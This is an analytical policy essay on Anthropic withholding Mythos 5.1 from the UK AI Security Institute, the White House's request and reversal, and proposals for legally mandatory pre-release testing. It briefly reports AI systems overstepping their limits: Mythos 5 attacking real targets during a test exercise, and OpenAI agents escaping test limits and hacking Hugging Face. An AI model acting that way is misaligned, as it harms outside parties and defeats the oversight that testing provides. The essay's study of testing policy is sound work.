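On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two forms with identical weights. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards on biology and hacking, and only vetted users could get it. The model was very good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Some of the browser's protections had been removed for the test.

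AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The Financial Times reported this about a week later, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations. Anthropic did not explain the decision. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Some in Britain worried that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

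In public the British government was much calmer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic", and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of the model's public release. Within about a week, AISI had therefore been able to test one American company's most powerful model before launch, but not another's.

eWeek pointed out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic limited that model to American organisations, so the same limit on Mythos 5.1 may not explain why AISI did not get it. Another possible reason is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets during an AISI exercise. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests afterwards. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, and a worry about one British test would not explain why other foreign governments also had to wait.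 The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only in the second week of September, after months of talks, and it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, but it had lost testing time before the launch and access to the version with looser safeguards. Both were part of its usual work with Anthropic. AISI had tested the launch version of Fable 5, according to SC World's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, and Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, included AISI's tests on simulated networks.

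### The "first time" claim

ITPro wrote that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. This is probably wrong, because Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test. The Financial Times reportedly went further, calling Mythos 5.1 the first major model that any developer had kept from AISI before launch. That claim is even harder to defend, because Google has acknowledged that it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

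Mythos 5.1 is the first model Anthropic is reported to have withheld from AISI before release since it began sharing models with the institute in mid-2024. The reason also seems new. In 2024 Anthropic cited practical difficulties, but by September 2026 it had given AISI unreleased models many times, so it clearly knew how.

### The request reported on 24 September

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the United States had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

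The senior official gave two reasons. One was "because they're American companies", and the official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The other was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

The security argument makes some sense for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. If American agencies get it first, they can find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before anyone abroad has the same tool. But this is a better argument for delaying foreign customers' access than for delaying AISI's, because AISI has generally tested unreleased models on the developers' own servers and keeps its findings confidential. The July incident showed that an AISI test can harm outsiders, but it isn't among the official's reported reasons.

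AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release about three weeks earlier. The claim about a standing policy could still be true if American officials had already finished reviewing Astra, since they had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. AISI's testing of Mythos 5 had also followed an American review.

It isn't clear when officials made the request or which models it covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's article, so the request could have stopped tests before release only if it was already in force by the launch date. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the request had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have made it by 1 September.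 Stan was more cautious, citing Politico's report that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far".

Almost nobody would discuss the request on the record. According to Stan, Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet heard back from the White House. The closest thing to an explanation was Anthropic's earlier launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, which said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to others, including international partners. The announcement confirms that the government had a say in who got Mythos 5.1, but not that it had asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI.

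On the British side, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The official confirmed the request to Bloomberg anonymously. Ministers were still trying to persuade the White House to change its mind, and a public protest might have made it harder for the White House to do so.

The request is well supported, even though every source for it is unnamed, because an official from each government described or confirmed it and the two officials had different interests. The link to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. The dates fit only if officials made the request weeks before anyone reported it, which is plausible given the talk of a standing policy.

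### The reversal reported on 11 October

Seventeen days after Politico's article, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters summary of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

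Accounts of the reversal differ on how firm the original measure was. Reuters wrote that the administration had "requested" that developers not share their models, while Butcher wrote that it had "ordered" them not to and called this a ban. Politico's account, the earliest, says the White House asked. None mentions a legal order covering AISI, so the companies were probably legally free to refuse.

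According to Butcher, the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters saw it as part of a softer American stance on international safety work, and noted that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The White House gave no public reason. It's also possible that American agencies had finished reviewing the September models, which would have made the reversal easier.

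In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan (2026) called AISI "a brilliant part of the British state" and said it would play a significant role in shaping international understanding of technical standards. AISI is much more credible in that role if it has tested the newest models.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request, because it comes from only one newspaper. But AISI's later work is consistent with a reversal. On 23 October, twelve days after the Telegraph's story appeared, AISI published its study of the July incident, which included hundreds of runs of Mythos 5.1, so British testers did eventually get to use the model. Twelve days is a short time to run and write up experiments on that scale, so AISI may have had the model before the story appeared.

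Companies that are allowed to share a model don't have to, so the reversal is not evidence that AISI received Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released since then, before the public did. A description of AISI's tests in the developer's safety document, as with Opus 5, would be better evidence, as would a dated statement like the Cabinet Office's about GPT-6 Astra. A mention of AISI alone would not be enough, as Google's statement about Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

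It is also unclear whether the White House has given up reviewing models first, or only the requirement that Britain wait for the result. This could determine how much time AISI gets. A developer might give American officials a model 30 days before release, as the June order envisaged. If the officials take ten days and then let AISI start, AISI has almost three weeks, enough for its standard tests, but if they take all 30, it gets the model on launch day.

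### Whether the request broke the Bletchley statement

The White House has a good defence for its request, because the clause on external evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries" gives the main role to the home government. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States, and an American agency is external to both companies. By asking to examine the models before they go abroad, the White House is arguably doing what the clause describes, and more actively than expected in 2023.

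The official referred to "American companies", but the clause concerns where a company develops a model, not who owns the company. This makes little difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could matter for Google DeepMind. Politico reported a request only to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI could see again after the reversal. If the request also covered a model that Google DeepMind had built in London, Britain could have claimed to be the home government, and the clause would have weakened Washington's case.

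The strongest argument against the request concerns cooperation. The statement expected governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities to work together on testing, and Britain qualifies, having tested models jointly with the Americans in 2024. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web. If he is right, making the better-equipped institute wait, perhaps until after the launch, makes the testing worse.

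Even so, the clause on working with other governments applies only "as appropriate", and the White House could argue that cooperation was not appropriate until American systems were secure. The statement also gave Britain no right to the models. If American officials had reviewed a model and kept their findings from Britain, that would have been harder to reconcile with the plan to share test results than the delay was. But the plan covers only sharing that is safe and secure, which leaves much room to refuse on national security grounds.

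The standard that outsiders should test a model before and after deployment doesn't help Britain much either, because the statement does not require the evaluator to be a government. Anthropic hired private firms to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from the model alone. In another external evaluation, METR examined how far the model could automate AI research.

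The request therefore did not breach the Bletchley statement, though it went against the cooperation that the participants said they wanted. Regularly withholding models from AISI until launch day would have undermined that cooperation more, but still would not have broken a specific commitment.

The more serious objection is that one government may end up as the only official tester of its own companies' models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that, in November, unnamed sources told the Associated Press that officials at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants its companies to beat their rivals has reasons to play down a bad result. A second government with its own staff and different interests is a useful check, though Britain also has a reason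 to go easy on the companies, because it needs their cooperation.

### A company's refusal and a government's request

AISI's testers don't have the model whether a company itself decides to withhold it or its government asks it to. But Britain should respond differently in the two cases, and the company deserves a different amount of blame in each.

A company that refuses a test for its own reasons, such as saving time or guarding secrets, has weighed those reasons against a test it had publicly called critical. Britain can offer the company better terms, such as shorter tests or stronger confidentiality. It can also name the company, as the Commons committee proposed in 2024, and hope that embarrassment will persuade it to allow the test.

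These measures are little use when the White House objects. Shorter tests would not have met its demand to go first, and naming Anthropic would have punished the company for complying with its own government. Anthropic also had more than embarrassment to fear, because export controls in June had forced it to withdraw two of its best models. Britain had to deal with Washington directly, and if the Telegraph is right, a few weeks of quiet lobbying worked. That was much faster than anything ministers achieved with the companies in 2024, but it depended on good relations between two governments that disagree about regulating AI.

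The companies still have some responsibility. The White House had made a request, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have asked when the review would end, or delayed a launch until AISI had also tested the model. At the least, they could have told the public that AISI had not tested a model and that the US government had asked them to wait. Anthropic told its customers part of this. If a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is obeying its government or using the request as an excuse.

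After the Mythos 5.1 story, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called it "just the start of what is to come" and argued that no serious British strategy could rely on AISI for more than two years. According to The Next Web, he reasons that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may come to see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The September request fitted his prediction well, unlike the October reversal. But the White House both made and withdrew the request informally, and could make it again before the next launch.

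## Proposals to make testing before release a legal duty

Anthropic did not break British law when it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, because Britain had no law on testing models before release. Labour had promised one almost three years earlier, on the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, and had been in government since July 2024.

### Labour's shrinking promise

Labour's pledge of 2 November 2023 was much firmer than the testing statement Sunak announced the same day. According to UKTN, Labour planned to oblige AI companies by law to put their new models through independent safety tests before releasing them. Sunak's statement neither placed a duty on the companies nor set a point by which they had to act. Labour's pledge did not specify which models the duty would cover, how long the tests would last or what would happen to a model that did badly, and the "independent"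 tester could have been AISI or a private firm.

The promise became vaguer as Labour approached power. In its June 2024 manifesto, the party offered binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but didn't mention tests. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers and didn't list an AI bill.

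By September the press had reported a more definite plan. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the technology department wanted a bill to make the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. The campaign group ControlAI notes that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the commitments mandatory.

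This could have been much weaker than the 2023 pledge, although it sounds similar, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the testing statement requires a company to give AISI a model. If Parliament had copied either text into law, Google could probably still have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI saw it. To give AISI a right to unreleased models, ministers would have had to write a new obligation.

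Putting AISI on a statutory footing wouldn't have made testing before release a legal duty either. The main benefit would have been independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. That government body was supposed to become independent but never did, and became less effective as a result. AISI wanted to work with more companies and expected a law underpinning its powers to make that easier, Hersey reported in November 2024.

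### The delays of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. The bill it described would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test, which was closer to Labour's original pledge. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that also covered copyright.

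Combining the testing duty with copyright made a quick law much less likely. The duty would have affected perhaps ten companies, but copyright had set musicians, publishers and film-makers against the whole AI industry.

The bill still hadn't appeared by 20 May 2026, when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", as Westminster Brief records. Three weeks earlier, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, had restated the government's view that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. Under this approach, a health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals and a financial regulator in banks. This works reasonably well for a tool with a known purpose, but a frontier model that can break into computer networks is dangerous before any regulated business uses it, when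 no existing regulator is responsible for it.

### The calls for a bill in autumn 2026

Pressure grew on 4 September, when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

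Three days later, speakers at an event in Parliament called for advanced AI to be licensed and for AISI to be established in law (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel then presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government rejected it but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

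The best-known call for legislation came on 14 September from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee's 20 recommendations would ban the use of AI to infer people's emotions and put due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

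Due diligence could well include testing a model before release. But a developer can test its own product without showing it to anyone else, so such a duty wouldn't necessarily give AISI access. In this respect the committee's bill would be much broader than Labour's 2023 pledge, and possibly weaker.

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. Others include the absence of safety evidence before release, the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

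The committee was right to separate these. A law on access would require a company to hand over its model, but AISI could not stop the launch if it then found something alarming. Ritchie makes the same point about the present arrangement in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

### Burnham puts international principles first

Senior MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about an AI bill on 30 November. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, it emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

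Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it, covering human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Under the guardrail on checks, "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". This guardrail doesn't mention testing before release and is so far no more specific than the Bletchley statement. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

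The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so an agreement there could cover Chinese developers, a clear advantage over the Bletchley arrangement. But a larger and more divided group will probably agree on looser wording, and a British bill that waits for the summit is unlikely to become law before 2028. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner because the technology is developing so quickly. Britain had also been cautious about an international effort already under way. In late September, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

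### The case for compulsion

After the Mythos 5.1 story, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". According to The Next Web, he argued that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Events that autumn support his criticism of voluntary access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, even though it regained access after 17 days.

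A legal duty would also treat competitors alike, so no company would lose customers by waiting for AISI to test its model while a rival launched. This seems to me a better argument than the one about enforcement, because it would apply even if every company wanted its models tested.

The Tony Blair Institute, which was wary of a strong law, accepted that companies in other industries have often ignored voluntary codes when nobody monitored or enforced them. AI companies haven't ignored AISI, but their cooperation has varied by company and launch, and the public has usually learned of gaps in it from journalists.

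Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that only legislation would let AISI compel access, but they spend most of their article on ways for AISI to depend less on unreleased models, such as helping private British testing firms to grow. This would make AISI more resilient, but it wouldn't replace the lost tests, since private firms also need the developer's permission.

### Whether companies would share less

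The main argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that AISI has obtained things no law would have required. In 2025, for example, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. AISI hadn't included this in the list of what it needed, published only months earlier, so a law based on that list wouldn't have required it.

A company acting under compulsion might instead provide the minimum. If a law required "access to the model" 20 days before launch, the developer could supply the customer version through an ordinary interface, have lawyers approve every answer to AISI's questions, and still comply. AISI would get enough time but would learn less than it did from OpenAI's voluntary help. Parliament could also require helpful-only versions and fine-tuning, but testers' needs change faster than legislation. The Tony Blair Institute therefore recommended leaving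 details such as thresholds and the type of access to expert bodies.

It also argued that AISI should have a statutory footing without becoming a regulator, because companies would trust it less if it could punish them. AISI would monitor compliance and report on it publicly, and somebody else would enforce the rules. This is sensible but solves only part of the problem, because companies would still know that anything they told AISI might reach the enforcer. The paper's contributors included Jack Clark of Anthropic and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta. Their companies had an obvious interest in whether AISI became a regulator, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

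The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not itself asked for testing to be compulsory. On 12 October 2026, the day after the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan for developing better safety practices with the industry. AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", but hoped the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards.

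I don't think this is strong evidence that a legal duty would be a mistake. AISI is part of the government, so it was unlikely to campaign for a law that ministers hadn't agreed to introduce. It also needed the companies' goodwill for its next test. But the statement does show that AISI was not using the loss of access in September to argue publicly for new powers.

A law could guarantee AISI a usable version of each model and a few weeks to test it, while leaving companies free to offer more voluntarily. Some might offer less than they do now, but AISI would no longer risk getting no access before a launch, as reportedly happened with Claude 3 and Mythos 5.1.

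### What a British law could reach

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledged. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to control what a company does with the model elsewhere.

If a law required developers to give AISI a model 30 days before offering it to British customers, a company planning to launch everywhere on 1 March would have to supply it by the end of January, and the law would work as intended. But the company could instead launch in America on 1 March, give AISI the model that day and release it to British customers on the 31st. AISI would finish testing before the British release, but criminals abroad could already be using the model against British networks. If the company published the weights, people in Britain could also download them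 on the first day.

The Tony Blair Institute concluded that measures which only slow or restrict a launch in Britain do little for safety. The delay would hurt British businesses. A duty triggered by a British launch wouldn't even have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially offered the model only to American organisations.

Britain has some ways to put pressure on AI companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the large American companies want to keep their British customers. The Tony Blair Institute mentioned fining companies or denying them government contracts or access to resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. It doubted that fines would have much effect and warned that if Britain demanded too much access from companies, other countries might demand the same.

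It suggested that Britain could avoid repeating tests by accepting a public-safety test done by another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This would spare companies a lot of work. But Britain would then rely on the US government's judgement of American models and lose the second opinion that makes AISI useful.

A British duty would also work much better against a reluctant company than against a reluctant American government. If one had applied in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required the testing, which might have been enough to defeat an informal request. If the American government had responded with export controls, as it had in June, the companies would have faced conflicting legal orders and would almost certainly have obeyed their own government.

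### American bills and European rules

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would supply an official tester and a consequence for a bad result, which the Bletchley statement lacks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on timing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Because the regulator would be American,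 AISI would still need an invitation from the US government or the developer's consent to test a model.

The EU already has some of the powers that British ministers have put off. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, whereas the Bletchley statement set no threshold. Developers of such models must test them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand access to a model to run its own evaluation, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 20-day guideline for evaluations is in the accompanying code of practice, which companies choose whether to sign.

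The EU AI Act doesn't require an official test before every launch. The Commission can investigate when it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk, but developers don't have to wait for its approval. The Act applies only to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer can stay outside it by launching elsewhere first.
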